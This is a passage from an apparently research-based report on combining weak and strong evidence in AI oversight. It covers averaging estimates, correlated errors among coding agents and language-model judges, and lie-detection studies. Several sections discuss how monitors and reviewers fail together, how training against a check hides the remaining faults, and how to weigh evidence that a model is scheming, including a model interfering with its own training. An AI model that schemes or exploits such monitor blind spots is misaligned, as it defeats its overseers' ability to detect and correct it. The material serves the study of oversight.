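Soll and Larrick's model in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), which Bednarik and Schultze (2015) explain in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compares averaging two estimates with choosing the one that seems better. Which strategy works better depends on how much the two judges differ in ability, how likely the decision maker is to spot the better one, and how much of their information is redundant. Averaging works better in most situations, except when one judge is clearly and recognizably better. The advantage of choosing then grows if both judges share a bias, since averaging can't remove it.

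People in their four experiments did nearly the opposite, choosing one estimate close to half the time and averaging in only about 20 percent of cases. In a representative study that Mannes and colleagues describe, participants who received advice kept their own estimate 36.1 percent of the time, adopted the adviser's 10 percent of the time, and gave an answer near the average 17.5 percent of the time. Perceived differences in expertise drove these choices, and participants often wrongly believed they had more expertise. A developer that weighs its own audit against an outsider's crude warning is in a similar position, with a stronger reason to prefer its own answer.

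Still, the developer may be right that its audit is much better. For unbiased and independent errors, Bednarik and Schultze say choosing the better estimate beats averaging when the other estimate's errors are more than 1.73 times as large, the same ratio as in the airline section. They also object that Soll and Larrick left out a third strategy, unequal weighting, which people used in more than 30 percent of cases.

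The right weights depend on the two error variances, which nobody knows exactly, so Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when the decision maker misjudges the ratio between them. The incident record from the airline section has nine times the audit's variance, and adding it at its best weight lowers the variance by 10 percent compared with using the audit alone. An overseer who underrates the record threefold, taking the ratio to be 27, gives it a weight of about 0.04 and still lowers the variance by 6 percent. One who overrates it threefold, taking the ratio to be 3, gives it a weight of 0.25 and raises the variance by 12.5 percent.

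Choosing one judge's estimate leads to much larger errors than weighting both when the decision maker picks the wrong judge, because the better estimate is then ignored. This is a reason to prefer a small preset weight over letting someone decide, case by case, which of two checks to believe.

### Small crowds of good judges

With more than two judges, one can compromise between following the best one and averaging everybody. Mannes and colleagues propose ranking the judges by past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the top few, typically three to six. They tested this on 40 sets of laboratory data, with nearly 1,400 participants and 31,700 estimates, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. The small crowds consistently outperformed the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the full crowd. The published version, *The wisdom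 of select crowds* (2014), draws on simulations and 90 archival data sets and recommends a crowd of about five knowledgeable judges.

Following the most accurate judge from the last period is risky because that judge was often just lucky. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. Sohn's forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Averaging the estimates of a few good judges reduces this risk, and it requires only a record good enough to pick out the better judges, not the single best one.

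In the film example, if the errors again have fixed sizes and unrelated directions, the average of the best two forecasters is off by 10, and so is the average of the best three. The best forecaster alone is also off by 10, while the average of all five is off by 12.

The small-crowd result compares leaving the weakest judges out with giving them an equal share, so it doesn't show that weak signals should get no vote. With the best weights, the two worst film forecasters would get about 7 percent of the weight between them. Including them would cut the root-mean-square error by only about 3.5 percent compared with the best weighting of the other three. Leaving them out is a sensible simplification when there are already three decent judges and no judge's errors are related to another's.

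An overseer's good checks tend to share errors, though. Ranking checks by accuracy alone would select similar evaluations and exclude the one that errs in the opposite direction.

### Two probabilities can't bracket a yes or a no

Bracketing, where one estimate is too high and the other too low, is possible for quantities but not for yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether a model is misaligned, the truth is either 0 or 1, so two probabilities are always on the same side of it. Averaging them therefore never gives a smaller absolute error than the mean of their separate errors.

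Squared error gives a different result. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the two probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the score of their average is lower than the mean of their separate scores by exactly

(p₁ − p₂)² / 4.

The outcome doesn't appear in this formula, so the gain is the same whether or not the event occurs. The gain arises because squared error grows more than proportionally with the size of the miss, so the two estimates don't have to straddle the truth.

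Suppose an audit puts the probability of misbehaviour at 0.02, a crude check puts it at 0.30, and the model does misbehave. The audit's squared error is 0.98² = 0.9604 and the crude check's is 0.70² = 0.49, for a mean of 0.7252. The average of the two forecasts is 0.16, and its squared error is 0.84² = 0.7056. This is 0.0196 lower than the mean, which matches the formula, but still much worse than the crude check. If the model is sound, the audit's squared error is 0.0004 and the average's is 0.0256, so the average is much worse than the audit. Whenever the two forecasts differ, one of them beats the average in any single yes-or-no case.

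*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs (2026)* makes this distinction when it averages repeated forecasts by the same AI system. Repeated runs are interchangeable, so beating their mean score is a fair test. The system in *AIA Forecaster (2025)* averages ten forecasts per question for a similar reason, although the returns diminish after a handful. An audit and a crude check aren't interchangeable, so beating their mean score is weak evidence that the crude check was worth including.

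Two probabilities can, however, bracket a true rate. Suppose 10 percent of models with this combination of evidence misbehave. Forecasting 0.02 for every such model gives a mean Brier score of 0.0964, forecasting 0.30 gives 0.1300, and forecasting the average, 0.16, gives 0.0936. The average beats both forecasts whenever the true rate is between 9 and 23 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, the audit's 0.02 scores 0.0100 and the average scores 0.0324, more than three times as bad. Serious misbehaviour after a clean audit is probably rare, so averaging the audit's estimate equally with an alarming one from a crude check will often overshoot.

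Combinations of weaker forecasters can beat a stronger one on yes-or-no questions when there is enough data to learn the weights. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 language-model forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they combined pairs of models that were each less accurate than the group's best. With learned weights, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, and came within 5 percent of its Brier score in all 16. Each group had about 70 candidate pairs, so this shows only that a suitable pair usually existed, and a typical pair might not do as well. Peng and colleagues also found that learning the weights mattered and that adding more models didn't reliably help.

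Their method also differs from simple averaging because the learned weights need not add up to one, so the combination can correct the overall level of the forecasts as well as mix them. No overseer has 1,000 release decisions with known outcomes from which to learn such corrections. *Forecasting (2020)*, a broad review of the field, warns that diversity helps when people average quantities but can make an average of probabilities worse.

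A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested AI systems on invented problems whose exact probabilities could be calculated. In one problem, a commercial service called Jev put the probability of the same event at 0.84 through one interface and 0.97 through another. The correct probability was about 0.69. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so it made sense to answer only if the probability was at least 0.90. Acting on 0.84 meant declining, for a loss of 0.10, while acting on 0.97 meant answering, for an expected loss of about 0.31. The average of the two, 0.905, is just high enough to answer, so it leads to the same expected loss of about 0.31. Picking one of the two estimates at random would have reduced the expected loss to about 0.20, even though the average has the better expected Brier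 score.

This result held beyond one example. Chen and Li compared averaging with random selection at 99 different penalties for declining. For each of the four systems they tested, averaging led to better decisions at some penalties and worse ones at others.

The same thing can happen with a release decision. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the overseer should hold the model when the probability is above 10 percent. Averaging estimates of 2 and 30 percent gives 16 percent, so the overseer holds the model. Averaging their log-odds gives about 8.6 percent, so the overseer releases it. The Brier guarantee doesn't cover averages of log-odds, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out, although such averages did better in some of the paper's tests. An overseer who gives a weak signal a vote therefore has to decide in advance whether to average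 probabilities or log-odds, as well as how much weight the signal gets.

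## Second opinions from similar sources: redundant software and language models

The easiest second opinion to get usually comes from a source much like the first, such as another language model or another team with the same instructions. Software engineers have used this idea, called N-version programming, since the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, two particular versions fail together on only one input in a million.

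The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

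The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

A second version would still have been worth having. The published counts imply that when one version failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test about 2 percent of the time. That is far above the average failure rate of 0.07 percent, but the other version was still right in about 98 percent of those cases.

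Pairs of versions varied widely around this average. One version from Irvine failed 97 tests, and a version from Virginia failed 94 of the same tests. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one. The least reliable version failed 9,656 tests but shared only 15 of those failures with a version that failed 1,149. The expected overlap for that pair was 11, so the two failed almost independently.

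### Why separate authors made the same mistakes

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. At least two recognised only one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs that the first version also failed. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had already gone through corrections in an earlier experiment. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

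Eckhardt and Lee had described the mechanism mathematically in 1985. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write and check code. For two reviewers, let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that each misses fault x. Even if they work separately and their misses are unrelated for any given fault, the share of all faults that both miss is

E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a(x)] E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x)).

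If two reviewers' misses were independent across all faults, the chance that both miss a fault would be the product of their average miss rates. When the same faults are hard for both reviewers, their miss rates have a positive covariance, which raises the chance above that product.

Suppose a tenth of all faults are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of the ordinary faults and 80 percent of the hard ones, or 17 percent overall. If their misses were unrelated, 2.9 percent of faults would get past both. Instead, 7.3 percent do, even though the reviewers have had no contact, and nearly nine tenths of those are hard faults.

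Testing can make the overlap worse. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes unique to one programmer but miss the ones that many people make. By the same reasoning, the problems left in an AI model after a good audit are likely to be those a similar audit would also miss.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding agents, which ran 23 models released in 2025 and early 2026. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. The agents did better than the students, since 27 of the 48 versions had no failures in a million tests. But two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

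Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The program had to compute the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared across agents and programming languages. In 146 pairs, the two versions were written in different languages and both had failures. In 81 of those pairs, both versions failed exactly the same tests.

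Ron and colleagues then tried every majority vote of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a vote. More than half of the single-version mean, 218 of the 387, came from one version that failed 10,469 times. About two thirds of the three-version groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures. Voting overruled the unusually bad version, but it did not correct the shared mistake when two of the three versions contained it.

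In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models on 224 programming problems to measure how much voting improves reliability. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30 percent when all the solutions came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so rerunning one model with a new prompt is a poor substitute for using a different model.

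### Language models that agree on wrong answers

It is harder to measure shared error when models answer questions, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this with

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

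If the two models match on 91 percent of questions, they score 0.5, because 91 percent is halfway between the 82 percent expected by chance and perfect agreement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) added two more corrections. Its measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities each model gives to the answers, so a model that prefers an answer by 51 to 49 and one that rejects it by 49 to 51 count as nearly alike. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

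This similarity also affected how models judged each other. Nine models marked other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the official solutions. The marks correlated with the similarity between judge and candidate at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is justified, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of its smaller relative's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the exam and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent. The judges were all open models from 2024.

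*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models of roughly the same age or older, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. It uses a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

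A shared developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 points on the larger one. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy had a bigger effect than a shared developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore help less than one would expect. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

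Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem. A very tempting wrong option will lead good models to make the same mistake, and an error in the answer key will make them look wrong together when they are right. A monitor reviewing an agent's actions has no fixed list of options or answer key, so these percentages may not apply to oversight.

### Three forecasters that count as 1.2

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

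Three models with an error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models, by the formula for the effective number of sources in the airline section. At a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to 2.1. Averaging the three models would reduce the variance of their error by about 15 percent at the higher correlation and 53 percent at the lower one. All three also overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and averaging would not remove that shared bias.

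However, 0.77 overstates how many avoidable mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. Suppose the true chance of every event is 50 percent, and two forecasters each estimate it with unrelated noise of 20 percentage points. Their errors correlate at 0.86, even though they share no avoidable mistakes.

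Some of the shared error was avoidable. On the questions that had probably not leaked, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.10, while the three models scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, which could update its forecasts as news came in.

Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing the published paper on select crowds. The data in Mannes and colleagues' earlier draft suggest a higher range. If equally good, unbiased judges had a correlation of 0.3 or less, averaging the estimates of a large panel should cut the typical error by at least 45 percent. Averaging cut it by only 21 percent for a whole panel of economists and 37 percent for laboratory participants, which corresponds to correlations of very roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

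*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) provides another check, using American forecasts from 1968 to 2023. Averaging more forecasters reduced the squared error only to about 80 percent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60 percent for inflation. Under the usual formula, those limits imply error correlations of about 0.8 and 0.6. These figures include errors that nobody could have avoided, because economic shocks surprise all economists at once. Still, they give little support to the idea that language models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's. A panel of human experts with the same training and data may be no more independent than a panel of models.

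### How independence is lost

Shared training data is the most obvious reason for models to err together. Companies train on much of the same public text, and some models are built on the same base model or trained on another model's outputs. Ghanem points out that verification standards define independence by who employs and pays the reviewer. Two organisations can fully meet such a standard while relying on the same model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found security flaws in at least 62 percent of the programs and broadly the same coding errors from each model.

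Reviewers with quite different training can still depend on the same input. If a transcript leaves out an action, every monitor that reads the transcript will miss it, and a persuasive but false explanation in the transcript may mislead all of them. Ron and colleagues traced some of their agents' failures to a passage in the specification that allowed two readings of an angle, an ambiguity that adding more agents wouldn't have removed.

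Independence can also disappear during the review. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view will tend to adopt its errors, so what look like two opinions are closer to one. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their judgement before they see the machine's, and cites an experiment in which this kind of design made people rely less on the machine. The recorded judgements also show how often the reviewer and the machine disagree. If a machine is known to be wrong some of the time and its reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer is probably adding nothing.

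Training a model against a check can ruin the check in a similar way. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe. Training rewards these agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

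Suppose a model produces 100 obvious faults and 10 subtle ones. A reviewer catches 95 percent of the obvious faults and 10 percent of the subtle ones, which is 96 of the 110, or 87 percent. If training removes the faults the reviewer caught, 5 obvious and 9 subtle ones remain. If new faults occur in those proportions, the same reviewer would catch only about 40 percent of them. A cruder check that catches half of each kind and was not used in training would still catch half, so it would now be better than the reviewer, although it was much worse before training.

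### Testing a pair of reviewers

Since independence differs so much between pairs, Ghanem proposes measuring it for each pair instead of inferring it from vendor names. The test compares a reviewer's miss rate on a particular builder's faults with its miss rate on faults that someone else planted. If the reviewer misses 30 percent of the builder's faults and 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is independent of the builder, and a ratio below 1 means it is especially good at finding the builder's mistakes. Ghanem does not apply the test to any real systems.

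Nogueira and colleagues use a related test for two programs, which also works for two reviewers. Plant T faults and count how many each reviewer misses, F₁ and F₂. If the misses are unrelated, both reviewers should miss about

F₁F₂ / T

of the faults. With 200 planted faults, of which an audit misses 20 and a cruder check misses 60, the expected overlap is 6. Suppose the actual overlap is 12. The standard deviation of the overlap under independence is about 1.95, so a count of 12 is more than three standard deviations too high, and the two checks clearly tend to miss the same faults.

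The crude check catches 70 percent of the 200 planted faults, but only 8 of the 20 that the audit misses, or 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is more useful to an overseer, but it rests on only 20 cases, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 61 percent. A better audit would miss fewer faults, so someone would have to plant more of them to estimate that figure as precisely.

This kind of ratio, like the correlation between misses, can look harmless when the second check is weak. If the check misses 70 percent of all faults, the ratio can't exceed 1.43, even if the check catches nothing that the audit missed.

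Ghanem also advises measuring each type of fault separately, because two reviewers may be independent on one type and not on another. The test needs examples without faults as well, to count false alarms. It has to be repeated whenever either model changes, and the planted faults should stay secret so that nobody can tune a model to them. This is feasible for faults in code but harder for deception or sabotage by an AI model, where planted faults may differ from real ones.

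### Why correlated doubt is hard to add up

Knowing that two pieces of evidence are related doesn't tell an overseer how to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If an overseer treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

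Some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each paper would certainly come out favourable for a sound model, but only half the time for a scheming one. Ten favourable papers then have a likelihood ratio of 1/1,024 if they are independent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers come out favourable whatever the model is like. The ratio for all ten is then

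0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

or about 1/10. If the chance of scheming was 10 percent to begin with, the ten papers reduce it to 1.1 percent. Treating them as independent would have given 0.01 percent, about a hundred times too low.

Forty more papers based on the same theory would lower the ratio by less than 1 percent. If a clean result from a single crude check that doesn't depend on the theory had a likelihood ratio of only 0.8, it would still cut the odds of scheming by a fifth.

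In practice, nobody knows the 10 percent, and often nobody has noticed the shared assumption. Checking every pair of sources wouldn't always reveal it, because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are. For example, three checks might each miss half of all faults. On every fault, either exactly one check misses or all three do, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Any two checks both miss a quarter of the faults, as independence predicts. But all three together also miss a quarter, twice the eighth that independence predicts.

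The pattern can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest it might help to map the dependencies explicitly, as some safety engineers do, or to rely on fewer pieces of evidence. But choosing the few that matter requires judgement, and if an AI agent makes the choice, the overseer has to trust that agent.

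### When a similar reviewer is still the better choice

A very capable reviewer may still be worth adding, no matter how closely its errors match those of the others. If a fault counts as caught when either of two reviewers flags it, the pair can never miss more faults than the better reviewer misses alone. Suppose the current reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. Adding a stronger model that misses 5 percent lowers the combined miss rate to 5 percent or less, however much the two models' errors overlap. Adding a fully independent rule that misses 60 percent lowers it only to 12 percent.

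Capable systems can find many flaws. Ghanem reports that the finalist systems in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities without human help. A reviewer that differs from the system it checks can also miss errors because of that difference. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents may make mistakes so unlike human ones that human reviewers don't think to look for them. An overseer who can pay for only one reviewer should therefore usually choose the most accurate one.

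A crude check can be worth adding once good reviewers are in place. The two reviewers in the earlier example each miss 10 percent of ordinary faults and 80 percent of hard ones, and together they miss 7.3 percent of all faults. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower that to 5.2 percent. A crude rule that misses 60 percent of faults of either kind would lower it to 4.4 percent. The rule is much worse than the third reviewer overall but adds more, because most of the faults the first two miss are hard, and the rule is twice as likely to catch those.

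False alarms can reverse the crude rule's advantage over the third reviewer. If both raise false alarms on 10 percent of sound cases, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 2.9 from the reviewer and 4 from the rule. The rule loses its advantage once its own false alarm rate passes about 14 percent, and crude rules often have higher rates than that.

The rule also has to catch faults that both reviewers miss. If it catches 45 percent of the ordinary faults and none of the hard ones, it still catches about 40 percent of all faults, but only 5.5 percent of those that both reviewers miss.

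The best candidates are checks that work differently from the reviewers. Ghanem's examples are tools that detect memory errors while a program runs, and formal proofs that a program meets its specification. Neither depends on what a language model has learned to find suspicious. But they cover only some problems. A memory checker, for example, won't detect that a program gives the wrong person access. For an agent that works online, a comparable check is to count its connections to outside addresses. A convincing explanation in the transcript doesn't change the count, but the count won't reveal harm that the agent does through a connection it was allowed to make.

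## Lie detection: when the weaker judge made the result worse

In most of the examples so far, a formula combined the evidence. More often, a person combines it by looking at a machine's result and deciding how much to trust it. Lie detection is a good test of this arrangement because experimenters can know for certain who lied.

For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 written statements about people's plans. Truthful participants described their most important activity outside work in the coming week, such as a brother's wedding. Each liar was given someone else's activity and had to pretend it was their own. The researchers trained a text classifier on 1,313 of the statements, using the share of words in categories such as emotion or time. It correctly classified 69 percent of the rest.

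Kleinberg and Verschuere then asked 586 people to judge 325 of the statements the classifier hadn't learned from. Each person read five and set a slider between 0 (certainly truthful) and 100 (certainly deceptive). One group worked without the classifier, with the slider starting at 50. For the other two groups, the slider started at the classifier's score, and one group could move it anywhere while the other could move it by at most 10 points. About three people in each group rated each statement, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

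| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths recognised | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% | 0.52 |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% | 0.49 |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% | 0.74 |
| Classifier using word categories | 69% | 76% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Classifier using parts of speech | 64% | 71% | 56% | 0.67 |

The last column shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truth. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

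People who could overrule the classifier did no better than people who never saw its score. Both groups agreed with it on 47 percent of statements, so the first group seems to have given the score no weight. The classifier was right on 215 of the statements this group judged and wrong on 95. The group reversed 165 of its judgments, and only 51 of those reversals (31 percent) corrected a mistake, while the other 114 introduced one. These counts imply that the group's accuracy was 49 percent, slightly below the reported 51 percent.

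Coin flips would have done equally well. When two verdicts on a yes-or-no question conflict, exactly one is right, so a classifier that is right 69 percent of the time will be right in 69 percent of its conflicts with a coin. If the errors are unrelated, a person's reversals are right more than half the time only if the person is more accurate than the classifier. A less accurate person can still help by reversing only the cases where they have information the classifier lacks.

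People didn't improve on the classifier even when it was unsure. On the 180 statements it scored between 40 and 60, the classifier was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people limited to 10-point adjustments and 55 percent for those free to overrule it. On the 27 closest calls, the people free to overrule it were right 60 percent of the time and the classifier 50 percent, but with so few statements, the 95 percent interval for the people's accuracy runs from 39 to 79 percent.

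### What truth bias explains

Kleinberg and Verschuere blame truth bias, people's tendency to assume that others are telling the truth. The judges called about three quarters of the statements truthful, whether or not they were. Those who could overrule the classifier also moved the lies almost twice as far towards "truthful" as they moved the truths. The classifier had scored the lies as more deceptive on average, so judges who ignored it had to move the slider further for lies, even if they weren't especially lenient to liars.

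Truth bias can't be the whole explanation. A judge who believes most people but can still tell lies from truths would give lies somewhat higher ratings, so a lower cut-off would recover the accuracy. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and for people working alone it was 0.52, so no cut-off would have helped much.

The group limited to 10 points shows the effect of the bias when little information is lost. Their AUC was almost as high as the classifier's, but they caught 60 percent of the lies, compared with the classifier's 76 percent. They also recognised more of the truths, so the accuracy hardly changed. An overseer who fears misses more than false alarms would find this a much worse result, unless they also lowered the cut-off. The limit still allowed the group to reverse many verdicts, because more than half of the scores were within 10 points of the middle. The group reversed 51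 verdicts, 23 of them correctly and 28 wrongly.

These judges were untrained people from an online panel who knew nothing about the writers' lives. The published instructions identified an AI program as the source of the score but didn't include its accuracy, which anyone would need to choose a sensible weight. Human involvement isn't always so harmful. Kleinberg and Verschuere cite an earlier study of fake hotel reviews in which people who saw a classifier's verdict were roughly 95 percent accurate, about the same as the best classifier.

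### What the right weight would have done

If a formula had combined the two verdicts by their likelihood ratios instead, it would have left every classifier verdict unchanged and kept the accuracy at 69 percent. People working alone called 24 percent of the lies and 22 percent of the truths deceptive, so a human verdict of "deceptive" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09, and a verdict of "truthful" has a ratio of about 0.97. Those ratios equal +0.4 and −0.1 decibans, compared with +2.8 and −4.0 for the classifier's verdicts. Since lies and truths were about equally common, the human verdict could never outweigh the classifier's.

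The formula could use the classifier's exact score instead of its verdict. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a human verdict could then change the result only when the score is between about 48 and 51 percent. Few statements fall in that range, and the classifier was right on only about half of them.

The human judges passed the test of independence that earlier sections recommended. The published counts imply a correlation of about −0.06 between the classifier's errors and those of people working alone. These people were right on 55 of the classifier's 100 mistakes, where coin flips would have been right on about 50. Someone who answers at random makes errors unrelated to anybody else's, so independence is useful only if the signal also carries some information.

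The human signal was nearly worthless, and it did serious damage only because it had so much weight. Letting people overrule the classifier lowered the AUC from 0.750 to 0.49. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and err independently, weighting them equally on the same scale would have lowered it to about 0.70, and the best weights would have raised it to 0.751.

### Pulse and eye movements

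Weak signals can also make a result worse when they are combined automatically. In *Deception Detection and Remote Physiological Monitoring*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) recorded 70 people while an actor dressed as a security official interviewed them. Each person answered 24 questions, lied on nine, and earned extra pay if the actor believed the lies. The researchers measured pulse with a sensor and eye movements from video.

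The study measured quick eye movements that have no visual purpose and become more frequent when people search their memory. While answering, 64 percent of the participants made more of these movements when they lied, a statistically significant result. But a rule that compared each answer with the person's own median rate was right only 54.5 percent of the time. Calling every answer honest would have been right at least 57 percent of the time, because most answers were honest. The same kind of rule applied to pulse was right 63.4 percent of the time.

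No combination beat pulse alone, which gave 63.4 percent. Flagging an answer when either signal flagged it (an OR rule) gave 59.8 percent, and flagging it only when both did (an AND rule) gave 58.1 percent. Two support vector machines, which learn from examples how to separate two classes, reached 62.1 and 62.6 percent. The test set had only 231 answers, so these two results are too close to 63.4 to show that learned weights did any harm, but they don't show any gain from the eye movements either.

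The OR and AND rules lost accuracy for an arithmetic reason that applies to any two yes-or-no signals. When the signals agree, both rules return the shared verdict. When they disagree, exactly one signal and exactly one rule are right. The accuracies of the two rules must therefore add up to the same total as the accuracies of the two signals, which here is 117.9. If one rule does better than pulse alone, the other must do worse than eye movements alone. When one signal is much weaker than the other, at least one rule will be much less accurate than the stronger signal.

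An OR rule beats pulse alone only if most of the answers flagged only by eye movements are lies. An AND rule beats pulse alone only if most of the answers flagged only by pulse are honest. Neither was true here. Speth and colleagues also found that the two signals overlapped, and they advise other researchers to focus on pulse.

An overseer might still accept the OR rule's lower accuracy if misses are much worse than false alarms, because the rule never catches fewer lies than pulse alone.

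### When irrelevant details weaken good evidence

The main psychological objection to admitting weak signals is the dilution effect. People tend to make less use of relevant evidence when they also get irrelevant details. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated this in 1981 by asking people to predict a student's grades. People who knew only that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week made strong predictions. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the average.

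Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment. They told participants that the average grade was about 3.0. Participants who knew only the study hours made predictions 0.575 from that average. Those who also read details such as that the student was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month made predictions 0.315 from it.

Other participants knew in advance that they would have to discuss their judgements in a recorded interview. Tetlock and Boettger expected this to make the effect larger, and it did. The distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so the irrelevant details removed most of the effect of the study hours. These participants thought harder about all the details, including the irrelevant ones. One decided that the student's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, which would mean lower grades.

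A release committee that has to defend its decision is in a similar position. Suppose an audit finds a serious problem, but a dozen crude checks find nothing. Each clean result should lower the committee's estimate of the odds of misbehaviour only slightly, if at all. A conscientious committee may still give the clean results so much weight that it doesn't act on the audit.

Professionals also show the dilution effect. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, a 2017 working paper, tested financial auditors judging fraud risk. It reports a significantly smaller dilution effect when the auditors answered in frequencies instead of probabilities. *The Moral Dilution Effect* extends the research to judgements of people's moral character.

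Researchers disagree about the cause. In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) found the effect in five experiments, but concluded that it didn't come from people combining the two pieces of evidence badly. In an earlier version, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, people judged the mixed evidence about right and overestimated the relevant evidence when they saw it alone. If that is what usually happens, the irrelevant detail corrects an overestimate. The grade experiments can't settle the matter because the student was invented, so there were no real grades to check people's estimates against.

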